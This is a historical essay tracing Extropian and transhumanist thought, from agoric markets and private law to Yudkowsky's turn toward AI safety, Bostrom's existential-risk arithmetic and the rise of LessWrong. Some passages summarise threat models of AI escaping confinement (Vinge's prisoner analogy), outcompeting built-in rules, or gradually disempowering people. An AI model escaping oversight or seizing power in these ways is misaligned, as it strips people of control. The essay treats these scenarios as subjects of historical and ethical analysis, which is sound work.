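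The scheme works badly for the asteroid because the investors would collect only after an impact, and only if enough of the economy survived to pay them. Bostrom's later argument that markets provide little incentive to reduce existential risks applies here. The example also shows how much deliberate design a computer market needs before order can arise spontaneously in it.

Miller and Drexler wanted markets of programs to do more than manage computer memory. They argued that human society is more intelligent than any of its members, since no individual could match the achievements of the computer industry. A system can be intelligent without a will or goals of its own if we measure intelligence by the range of goals it can achieve and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. A market of programs might become superhuman in this sense. Programs would be unable to break the market's basic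 rules, and the choices of human customers would steer it towards human purposes. Miller and Drexler also expected programs to hire people sometimes.

This picture of superhuman AI is very different from that of a single mind that improves itself. It is also more reassuring, but only as long as people remain the main customers. If programs came to hold most of the money, prices would steer the system towards whatever the programs spent it on.

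Some of the proposal came true. Amazon began auctioning spare computing capacity in 2009, and users of the Ethereum blockchain pay a fluctuating fee for each step that a program runs. But companies typically train large neural networks by adjusting billions of numbers to reduce a measure of error, and the networks don't use prices internally. Max More had counted neural networks as spontaneous orders because nobody designs their connections one by one. They fit that category poorly by his own test, since the trainers choose the goal.

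### The Extropian Principles

The route from Hayek to the Extropians is well documented. Miller and Drexler put quotations from Hayek at the head of several sections, More repeated their definition of an agoric system in 1991, and such systems appear as an example in the creed that he posted to the list in July 1996. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, set out five principles:

- **Boundless expansion:** seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, and spreading into the universe.
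- **Self-transformation:** improving oneself morally, intellectually and physically, including by altering the brain.
- **Dynamic optimism:** expecting good results and acting to bring them about, as opposed to having faith that they will come.
- **Intelligent technology:** using science to overcome the limits that biology and culture impose.
- **Spontaneous order:** preferring decentralised and voluntary cooperation to central direction.

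More revised the text repeatedly. In the August 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, a goal of the first principle was "personal power"; in the 1996 version it was "effectiveness". The largest changes came in October 1998 with *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), which was less libertarian in its wording throughout. Boundless expansion became "perpetual progress", dynamic optimism became "practical optimism", and "open society" replaced spontaneous order. More also added principles of self-direction and rational thinking.

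| Subject | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred environmentalism | "market-mediated" | "non-coercive" |
| What encourages conservation | "the market price system" | "an effective economic system" |
| Political order | Society is moving away from democracy, towards power shared among autonomous agents | Extropians can pursue their goals in many open societies, but not in authoritarian ones |
| Government | Scepticism of political solutions | Scepticism of coercive ones, and support for the rule of law |

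In August 1996 More told the list that he had been thinking for well over a year of dropping spontaneous order, because most people found the idea hard to grasp and it might suggest that Extropians liked every spontaneous order and everything it produced. He seems to have kept his faith in markets. His first choice of replacement was "self-ownership", which is, if anything, a more libertarian idea, and in September he listed free markets and spontaneous order among its components.

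Two years later, in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked for comments on the first draft of the new version. He wanted the style to feel "more sober". When he announced the nearly final text that October, he mentioned that open society had replaced spontaneous order since the previous draft, but he gave no political reason for this late, decisive change.

"Open society" is the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase, and the new text also borrowed his preference for piecemeal reform. But it kept Hayek's central claim that no group of experts can understand and control a whole economy. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, wrote that More had distanced himself from the "libertarian flavor" of early Extropianism. That is a fair description of the documents, but I am less sure it describes More, who had changed his language more clearly than his view of central planning.

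Some members disliked the change. In *v2.5 vs v3.0*, Walker (2000) complained that the principles she had been chanting for years now sounded "politically correct". The last version, *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), was milder still, and mostly replaced statements about what Extropians believe with statements about what extropy means.

### Law from competing courts, forecasts from bets

More's co-founder Tom W. Bell applied the same reasoning to law. In *Privately Produced Law* (Bell, 1991), which first appeared in *Extropy*, he pointed out that a state could hire private soldiers and police and still be a state, so long as it made the law. A true anarcho-capitalist therefore had to explain how people could have laws without a state. Bell proposed that courts and legal codes should compete for customers.

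Bell began with Hayek's claim that customary rules existed before courts and written laws, because groups without such rules could not live together. His main example was Anglo-Saxon England, where groups of ten or twelve people promised to pay one another's fines. This gave members a reason to watch one another and expel persistent offenders. Few people would deal with someone no group would vouch for. Wrongdoers usually compensated their victims, whereas under later royal law their fines went to the king. Bell thought commercial arbitration was reviving private law in the United States, where the largest arbitration association received 52,520 cases in 1989, 36% more than in 1980.

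Bell knew of the main objections. The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner had argued that private judges depend on state courts to enforce their decisions, produce too few precedents and create a confusion of jurisdictions. He thought that the economist Bruce Benson had answered them with cases such as the medieval law merchant, the private commercial law of European traders. But arbitration in America is poor evidence for law without a state, because courts there enforce arbitrators' awards. Bell's own history also counts against him, because in it the English kings won the competition between legal systems through their power to tax and use force. He doesn't explain what would stop a strong protection firm from doing the same.

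The theory also drew interest outside the mailing list. Bell went on to direct telecommunications and technology studies at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank. According to a note in *The feasibility of privately produced law* (Bell, 1999), an earlier version of the article won a Hayek prize from the Mont Pèlerin Society, which Hayek had founded.

The cryptographer Hal Finney pointed out on the list that private law need not be libertarian (Finney 1997, *Re: Lorrey's Dreaded Psychoses*). If people buy the laws they want to live under, a freedom that most of their neighbours detest may cost more than anyone can afford. His argument applies to many Extropian projects, including morphological freedom, the claimed right to alter one's own body.

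Robin Hanson wanted to use markets to find out what is true. He proposed a system he called idea futures, in which people would bet on disputed claims, such as that a particular technology will exist by 2030. A bank sells a pair of tickets for a dollar. One ticket pays a dollar if the claim proves true and the other if it proves false, so the bank takes no risk. People then trade the tickets. If the first kind sells for 30 cents, the price is in effect an estimate that the claim has a 30% chance of being true. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% can expect to gain 20 cents on each ticket, and their buying will push the price up.

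Hanson was adapting Hayek's argument. In a market, no one has to collect all the evidence in one place, because anyone who has some of it has a reason to trade on it. He hoped such a market would reward scientists for being right, whereas existing institutions often rewarded them for being fashionable or well connected. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) described the idea as speeding up human thought with tricks from the stock market.

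Idea futures work well only when somebody can settle the question within a reasonable time and enough traders care about the answer. They are nearly useless for the question that later divided the Extropians most, which was whether AI would kill everyone. A ticket that pays out if AI kills everyone is worthless to its owner, because nobody would be left to collect the money. Its price would stay near zero however likely traders thought the disaster was. People can still bet on warning signs, such as how fast AI improves, but they would then have to argue about what the signs mean.

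### What the list discussed, and who was on it

The public archive begins in July 1996, so it covers only the end of the mid-1990s. Posts from that first year already contain many of the arguments people now make about AI and existential risk. The share of posts that concerned danger is harder to judge. The interactive archive tags messages by keyword and groups them by topic, which would allow a rough count, but that count could include posts that mention danger only to dismiss it.

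The Principles that More posted that July show what the group wanted newcomers to read. They mention artificial intelligence once, in a list of technologies that will speed up change. More favoured "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies, but in the same sentence he refused to stifle progress. He also accused some environmentalists of hallucinating catastrophe. Yudkowsky's later posts show that people on the mailing list were more worried than the Principles suggest.

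A thread from August 1996 came close to the modern argument, though it wasn't about AI. More and Sarah Marr, another subscriber, discussed whether a spontaneous process can produce something harmful to spontaneous order. Marr thought that it could not, by definition, and that whenever it seemed to, some other process must have intervened. More agreed, though the exchange also helped persuade him to drop the principle. Marr's definition rules out counterexamples, but it gives no reassurance about what a free market will produce. Competing companies could still build a machine that takes over the economy, and the result would be much the same whether or not we called the last step spontaneous.

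Peter Voss, who later founded an AI company and helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", also commented on the Principles that month, but only to say that most people can't remember more than four or five items in a list. A famous person's appearance in the archive does not necessarily mean that they contributed to the debate about AI.

The active members were not always the people who are famous now. The Observer (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City. Bostrom, who was there in the mid-1990s, later named Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Finney and Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars, though his choice reflects his own taste. He also noted that some of the people who liked to talk there "were not necessarily joiners".

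According to Reboil's *Extropy*, the magazine's most frequent contributor was J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher, who wrote six articles. Nick Szabo, who developed the idea of smart contracts, wrote four, and Finney and the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote two each. Writing for the magazine doesn't show that someone read the list, let alone accepted the Principles, but a history of Extropian ideas should still give Hall more space than Julian Assange.

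In 1995 seven members of the group, including Drexler and Szabo, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither had happened by December 2026, so any estimate before then was too early, though later ones could still prove right. The Extropians took seriously possibilities that most people ignored, but that didn't make them reliable at predicting when or in what order these would happen.

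### The World Transhumanist Association and the case for government

In early 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. According to Bostrom, they wanted a movement that was politically broader and more academically respectable, without the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier gatherings. As a co-founder, Bostrom has a stake in this account, but his claim about politics fits the association's later history. More was also looking for a more sober style that year, which suggests that he saw a similar problem.

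This was less hostile than the word "split" suggests. More contributed to the association's founding list of questions and answers, on which more than fifty people commented. He had decided to give up spontaneous order as a principle two years before the new association began, so it did not cause that decision, though it may have influenced what he finally put in its place.

The argument over democracy came later. James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Hartford, became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association after a meeting in 2001 and turned a loose network into a formal organisation, which had about 3,000 members by 2005. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* he argued that transhumanists need democratic government. He thought people would accept powerful new technologies only if they trusted them to be safe, and that this trust required public regulation. He also thought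 that if only the rich could afford to live longer or become more intelligent, everyone else would have good reason to want a ban. Hughes therefore wanted the state to both regulate enhancement and help pay for it.

Libertarians can reply that a government strong enough to provide enhancement is also strong enough to forbid it or force it on people. They can point to American eugenics laws. As Bostrom recounts in his history, authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under these laws between 1907 and 1963, while the United States was a democracy. Competition also lets people try different treatments and learn from the results, whereas a single regulator may impose the same mistake on everybody.

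The precedent is a good argument for constitutional limits on what majorities can do to individuals. It is a weaker argument for abolishing government, because a hostile majority can still outbid the minority in Finney's market for law.

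## Risk: from fear of stagnation to fear of extinction

The Extropians argued about courts and constitutions, but they mostly agreed that the threat they faced was growing old and dying unless somebody found a way to prevent it. Their name plays on entropy, the tendency of things to decay, and Ough explains that they thought living beings should be able to defy decay and stay vital indefinitely. Anything that slowed research would therefore lead to more deaths, and the state had the most power to slow it.

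Drug regulation provides the best case for ranking dangers this way. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites an estimate that slow approval by the US Food and Drug Administration prevents 5,000 casualties a year from harmful medicines and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. On those figures, slow approval causes 4 to 24 times as many casualties as it prevents. But the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify. Thalidomide deformed some 10,000 children worldwide, only 17 of them in the United States, whereas nobody can name the people who died waiting for a drug the agency approved later.

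This reasoning holds only if people survive their mistakes. Doctors can notice that a medicine is hurting patients, for example, and its maker can withdraw it. The reasoning fails for a technology whose first serious accident could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to withdraw it. Much of the current disagreement between the AI safety movement and the accelerationists is about whether AI is such a technology.

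Yudkowsky seems to have held these views before he met the Extropians. His father used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle replied to people who thought the Earth was running out of resources. Family and science fiction explain his dislike of regulation better than the Extropians' mailing list does.

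### Machines that copy themselves and minds that escape

The first strong warning in this milieu came from Drexler, an enthusiast, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed assemblers, tiny machines that would build things by putting molecules in place. Some could copy themselves. Drexler imagined one that makes a copy in 1,000 seconds, after which both machines make copies, and so on. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of materials first.

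Drexler feared that somebody might accidentally release replicators that would outcompete living bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust, a danger now usually called grey goo. He also feared that governments might deliberately use the new machines against their own people. Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that Drexler thought governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

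Drexler wanted the democracies to continue their research, stay ahead and build defences. He expected less scrupulous rivals to take over any research the democracies gave up. He later worried less about accidents. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would not need self-copying machines that could survive outside a factory.

Vinge's essay applied similar reasoning to minds. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to come from computers, networks, biology, or close links between people and computers, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Such a mind could design a better one in less time, which could then design another that was better still. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be our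 tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge considered three ways to avoid the danger and rejected them all. Governments could ban the research, but every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else succeeded first. Drexler had suggested confining the machines and examining their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that the prisoner has a year to plan an escape for every 32 seconds that pass for the masters. Programmers could also build rules into the machine, but rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour.

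Vinge thought human extinction was possible, but he wasn't sure it was the most frightening outcome. He had hoped that raising human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he found it "a little scary" too, since it might create a sinister elite with the competitive instincts of an evolved animal. He thought people could still try to set good initial conditions, though he admitted that perhaps nobody knew what these were.

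Vinge's argument against a ban is his least convincing. A country gains an advantage from a superhuman machine only if it can control the machine, and Vinge argued that nobody could. Two governments that both believed him would have no reason to race. A race requires at least one government to doubt the danger or think it can manage it. That is quite likely, but governments can change their minds.

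### Yudkowsky changes his mind

A reader who accepted all of Vinge's essay might conclude that the right people should reach the singularity first, and Yudkowsky drew roughly this conclusion. In a 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled that a sentence of Vinge's about the singularity had shown him at once how he would spend his life. He announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians in November 1996. The essay included what Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, called the interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

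The essay opens with a calculation, which Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speeds double every two years. Once computers do the research, the first doubling still takes two years, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 4, so speed would become infinite within four years.

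The result depends on every part of the work speeding up together. If each new generation of chips needs a factory that takes a year to build, no doubling can take less than a year, and speed grows quickly but never becomes infinite. *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection on Hanson's website, includes a similar objection that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular.

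In 1997 Yudkowsky also had an argument for why the result would be good. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reconstructs it:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else, so we can leave this case out of the calculation.
3. If life has a meaning, people have failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy. A superintelligence could find it.
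4. So we should build one. Anybody who objects that it would kill everyone is claiming either that killing everyone is right or that nothing is, and in the second case it isn't wrong to build it.

The argument leaves out a third case, in which a superintelligence understands perfectly that an outcome matters a great deal to people and still does something else.

Yudkowsky wrote this account eleven years later, and warned that he did not trust his memory and found his old writings too painful to reread. But older documents support his account. In a 1999 post to the Extropians, he left it to the machines to decide whether to keep humans. *Real meaning of life has been found*, a LessWrong post, quotes an early FAQ in which he answered "Yes" when asked whether an AI with no initial goals could reason its way to some. The LessWrong user who quoted the FAQ still agrees with it and thinks Yudkowsky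 was wrong to abandon it.

Yudkowsky feared extinction before he became cautious about AI, and at first that fear made him want to build AI faster. In 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow technophiles say that defending against nanotechnology would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. He replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) concluded that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He proposed an institute to fund the work and expected to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to evade regulation if it passed. If necessary, the project could move to Australia or China. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000.

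Yudkowsky's doubts began that year with a small concern, which he describes in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, was probably one of them. Yudkowsky still believed that a superintelligence would do what was right, but he started to work out a fallback morality in case he was wrong. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length attempt to explain how programmers could make an AI benevolent, which he thought of as a contingency plan.

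According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky had by then stopped believing that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. His strategy hardly changed. He still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had the money, and he repeated the standard arguments against banning or controlling technology. He did drop his plan for a huge open-source project, and he later attributed this to his new worries. But in a note he added to the plan by April 2001, he gave a different reason, that a small private team might now be enough, and did not mention danger.

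Yudkowsky dates the real break to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls realizing that his 1997 proposals would have killed him, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. He had known that an individual could die, but he had treated the future as indestructible. He decided to stop until he knew it was safe to continue.

Yudkowsky dropped the premise that greater intelligence brings better goals. That premise combines the claim that a superintelligence would know what is right with the claim that this knowledge would make it act accordingly. He had to give up only the second. For example, someone could take a machine that is extremely good at finding ways to increase human happiness and put a minus sign in front of its goal. The new machine would plan just as well and know just as much about happiness, but it would try to reduce it.

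Yudkowsky now calls the idea that intelligence can serve almost any goal the orthogonality thesis. When he asked the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan which step of the case for AI risk he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". This removes a guarantee of safety, but expecting a catastrophe requires further premises. One is that an AI with a goal unrelated to human welfare, such as making paperclips, would still have a use for the atoms in our bodies. Others concern how likely developers are to give an AI the wrong goal and how quickly it could become too powerful to correct, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008.

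He kept most of his other beliefs, including that AI could soon become vastly more powerful than people, that a posthuman future would be wonderful, and that governments would do little that was sensible about AI. He now thought his hopes for science and private industry were equally misguided. Changing one premise about goals was enough to make him argue for stopping AI development instead of speeding it up.

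The race to build AI also remained a problem. Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, commented on the 2008 post that making AI safe would probably take longer than building it, so anybody who put safety first was unlikely to be first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in reaching an outcome sooner if you had no reason to think it was good. Both were right, and cautious developers have faced the problem they described ever since.

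The institute changed along with its founder. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, the event the 1999 plan was meant to hasten.

### Bostrom counts the future

Bostrom had read many of the same authors, but he argued as a moral philosopher. His 2002 paper "Existential Risks" defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) restated the definition.

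The second half of the definition covers the Extropians' older fears of stagnation and the state. In 2002 Bostrom divided existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bangs are sudden extinctions, such as one caused by a badly programmed superintelligence. In a crunch, people survive but never become posthuman. One of his examples was a misguided world government that stops technological progress.

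The first half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk doesn't mention humans. Maisonneuve (2010) reported that some people who looked forward to the singularity took comfort in the thought that, if humans did not survive, something of independent value would at least fill the universe. Someone who believes this can accept Bostrom's definition and still deny that our replacement by machines would be an existential catastrophe.

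*Astronomical Waste* asks what we lose by waiting to settle the stars:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second. A human brain needs about 10¹⁷ or fewer.
3. The supercluster could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives.
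4. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

For readers who do not believe in simulated minds, he also assumed 10 billion biological humans around each star. On that assumption, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives.

The numbers seem to favor going as fast as possible, as Bostrom acknowledges, but he adds that we might never reach the stars. If the stars remain usable for T years and our chance of reaching them is P, a delay of d years that raises that chance by Δ is worthwhile when (P + Δ)(T − d) > PT, or d < ΔT ÷ (P + Δ). With T at a billion years and Δ at one percentage point, the limit on d is at least 10 million years, because P + Δ cannot exceed 1. If P starts at one half, the limit is nearly 20 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, longer than the billion assumed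 here, which is why Bostrom can say "over 10 million years".

The number of lives lost each second cancels out of this formula because it multiplies both sides. The trade-off between speed and safety would therefore be the same for a civilisation of a thousand people, as long as it lasted a billion years. The huge populations matter when Bostrom compares reducing existential risk with other good causes, such as fighting malaria.

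In his footnotes, Bostrom cites Drexler on nanotechnology and Robert Bradbury, another regular on the Extropians list, on computers built around stars. He also cites Vinge's essay as it appeared in the *Whole Earth Review*. He thanks Hanson and academic moral philosophers such as John Broome and Roger Crisp. He took his picture of the future largely from the transhumanists and his ethics from utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, distinguishes three kinds of transhumanist future, which she finds partly in conflict. One depends on individual liberty, another on the market's ability to order knowledge, and the third on adding up interests over the long term. Bostrom's paper belongs with the third and owes little to More's politics.

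### When the same arithmetic favours speed

If delay does not make us safer, Δ is zero and every year of waiting loses about 10³⁶ lives, on Bostrom's larger estimate, with no gain in safety. This could happen if researchers can learn to make powerful AI safe only by building it, or if a pause by careful developers merely lets careless ones catch up.

Delay can also increase the risk of extinction. Suppose nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that a good AI would remove add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. A ten-year pause then adds about one percentage point of risk. If the pause reduces the risk from AI by only half a point, the total risk rises. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan used the same reasoning, with nanotechnology as the danger that made delay risky.

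A low estimate of the risk from AI gives the case for speed less support than it seems to. If the risk is one in a million and a delay could remove it completely, Bostrom's formula still allows a delay of 1,000 years. Verdon considers the risk "zero or near zero", but a utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's premises would have no reason to wait only if the risk were zero or waiting did not reduce it.

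The formula also depends on civilisation being safe once it gets past the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that if the risk remains high for ever, we cannot expect a billion years. With a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, the expected future is only about 1,000 years long, and reducing the present risk by one percentage point is worth ten years of delay. To justify a delay of millions of years, Bostrom's defenders have to argue that we live in an unusually dangerous period and that the danger will later fall almost to nothing. A well-behaved superintelligence might reduce the danger that far, but the argument then needs this as an additional premise.

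Bostrom also considered the view that we should care only about people who are alive now or who will exist anyway. If none of them can live to see the stars settled, extinction would shorten each of their lives by about 40 years, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. If some might live that long, speed also matters, because people die of old age while we wait. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey's figure of more than 100,000 deaths a day from causes that almost never kill the young. That is nearly half a percent of the world's 8 billion people each year. If advanced AI would save all of them, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile.

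| What one assumes | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| All future lives count, and the future lasts a billion years | 0.0000001 percentage points |
| All future lives count, but a 0.1% yearly risk continues for ever | 0.1 percentage points |
| Only people now alive count, and AI would cure ageing | about 0.5 percentage points |

The last row is close to what More argued in 2026. It is the old Extropian fear of death and fits easily into Bostrom's framework.

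### Objections to the premises

Many people reject the idea that creating a happy life is as good as saving one. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called it "very contentious" in a January 2014 discussion with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014). Bostrom had already replied that his conclusion requires only that some significant part of what is good adds up across people and times. This answers those who give future lives less weight, but not those who give no weight to merely possible people.

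Another reply is that reducing extinction risk would be very important even if we counted only people alive today. In a world of 8 billion, each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. This would not justify waiting ten million years, but nobody is proposing that. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an article for *Time*, suggests that making superhuman AI safe could take at least 30 years, half the time AI had taken to reach its abilities at that point. By the standard in the table's last row, a 30-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 14 percentage points. Somebody who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that we will almost certainly die otherwise can easily accept this, while somebody who puts the total risk at 5% cannot, and they disagree more about the probability than about the ethics.

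Nobody knows the probability of human extinction, because it has never happened and there are no past frequencies to estimate it from. Karnofsky called the claims about settling the stars "complete guesswork and speculation". Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the chance of settling the stars, this outweighs their effect on when we do it. But a slight effect could raise or lower that chance. A campaign that warns governments about superintelligence might lead them to regulate it, or to want it for themselves.

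Defenders of the argument can reply that refusing to guess is also a choice, since developers will go ahead meanwhile. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%. At that probability, the argument doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous number of lives, but the figure was only his opinion. Caplan and Yudkowsky did find a way to bet on the question. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Because the pessimist is paid first, the bet avoids the problem that made Hanson's tickets useless for this question.

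Gleiberman objects to the definition of existential risk. If it includes failing to reach our full potential, and that potential is posthuman, then failing to invent superintelligence is also an existential risk. The same people can then warn that a technology is dangerous and insist that humanity must have it, which she finds somewhat paradoxical. She also claims that the talk of safety was a way to rebrand transhumanism.

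She is right about the definition. By Bostrom's standard, a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence might count as a crunch. But people can consistently think a technology is both dangerous and valuable, as they do with surgery. They can also interpret "potential" differently. Someone with no wish to become posthuman may still think that a dictatorship no one could ever overthrow would ruin humanity's future. And people who reject Bostrom's hopes for the future still have every reason to care about the half of the definition that concerns extinction.

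Bostrom used "astronomical waste" in his title to mean the loss caused by delay. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase today typically mean the loss from failing to expand at all, and several use it for extinction.

### Risks without a catastrophe

Besides extinction and lost potential in Bostrom's sense, AI safety researchers now study how criminals might use AI to make weapons or attack computer networks, and how companies or governments might use it to seize power. *Singularity principles* describes a stage at which AI does almost all jobs better than people, so that most people have no economic value and depend on whoever owns the machines. At a later stage, the machines make all the important decisions and people have no real say in their future.

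Neither stage requires a sudden takeover. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that states and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that AI could slowly remove this need. This is close to Drexler's fear of governments that no longer need citizens, and a libertarian can share it without caring about lives in distant galaxies.

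Decisions are harder under the wider idea of risk than they were in 1999, when Yudkowsky needed to compare only the arrival dates of two technologies. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to use makes it harder for a few owners to dominate everyone else, but it also gives the model to people who want to build weapons. Keeping it in a few well-guarded laboratories has the opposite effects.

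## Rationality: how a mailing-list argument became a movement

Yudkowsky began to leave the Extropians' list in April 1999, while he still wanted the singularity as soon as possible. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate mailing list for people who shared that goal. He called the Extropians' list its "original parent" and repeated three complaints about it: members said too little about what to do now, lacked the resources to act, and wrote too many poor posts. He would approve every subscriber himself, but would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" with a passing interest because the circle already had plenty of intelligent people and little money.

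He also excluded philosophy, techniques of personal improvement and the question of whether a future was desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to discuss these could go back to the Extropians. Ten years later, philosophy and personal improvement took up much of LessWrong, so the inheritance was not direct.

SL4, which Yudkowsky started in 2001, lasted longer. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the highest level on his scale of how much talk about the future a person can take calmly. According to Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, its few subscribers came from groups such as the Extropians and included some researchers who hoped to build general AI. Relations with the old list stayed friendly, and the Extropy Institute lent SL4 a server for its first live chat. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) warned newcomers that SL4 was a "topic focus" list and not a "free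 speech" one. The Singularity Institute also used SL4 to reach supporters. Its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), had fundraising news, openings for volunteers and a statement from Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and Extropian regular.

In 2006 Yudkowsky drafted two chapters for a book Bostrom was editing, one on AI as a global risk and the other on the cognitive biases that distort people's judgment of such risks. Anyone warning the public about a danger nobody had seen would have to explain why intuitions about it were unreliable. He announced both drafts on the successor to the Extropians' mailing list, where Hanson (2006), in *Two draft papers*, called the chapter on biases excellent and attacked the one on AI. That November Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias with support from the Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily, and in 2009 his posts became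 the founding texts of LessWrong, where any reader could post and vote.

LessWrong soon supplied the Singularity Institute with recruits. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong users gathered in a big house in Santa Clara, with the institute's backing, to work on reducing existential risk. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) invited others to join and wrote that with this crowd "it felt like I was learning to think". Somebody copied the invitation to SL4.

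People also came to the movement by other routes. Wei Dai, an Extropian, ran a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist, and had cited three authors when he founded it. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, noticed that two of them, Bostrom and the cosmologist Max Tegmark, were now on the Singularity Institute's advisory board. Perhaps people who take one strange idea seriously tend to do the same with others.

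### What survived the move

The Extropians wanted to improve themselves in every way, including how they reasoned. Their *Transhumanist FAQ* had a chapter of "tools" with questions about how human reasoning typically goes wrong and how people could think more critically. The rationalists made better reasoning the centre of their version of self-improvement.

They also kept Hanson's interest in betting, but turned it from a proposal for institutions into a personal habit. A rationalist who makes a claim should be ready to give a probability and bet at those odds. If someone says "70%" about a hundred different claims, roughly seventy should turn out true. They continued to argue frankly, too. Under "Crocker's rules", named after the Extropian subscriber Lee Daniel Crocker, a person lets everyone else criticise that person as bluntly as they like.

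More's principle of dynamic optimism conflicted with these habits. A person who decides in advance to expect good results can't also base the odds on evidence. Yudkowsky had already made a similar complaint about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books extrapolated exponential trends to a wonderful future. Maisonneuve reports that Yudkowsky would ask Kurzweil from the audience at conferences whether the singularity was good or bad and what people could do about it, and that Kurzweil had no answer.

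Politics caused more trouble on the old list. In October 2001, Whitaker invited "hardcore libertarians" to a new list, where most of the recent talk was about getting guns and training with them (*'exi-liberty' list created*, 2001). He wanted an alternative to an existing list whose owner, he complained, got into long and fruitless political arguments. More replied that Whitaker was welcome to start a list but could not use the Extropy Institute's initials for it.

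Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Politics Is the Mind-Killer" gave the rationalists a theory of why people reason badly about politics. He argued that humans evolved in small groups where being on the losing side could be fatal, so they treat arguments as soldiers and feel that criticising a bad argument for their own side is treason. He objected to a textbook logic puzzle about whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist, because it would annoy Republican students and make them learn less, and another subject would work just as well. A LessWrong post, *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*, points out that the essay advised choosing less-charged examples where possible, and that some readers had turned this advice into a ban.

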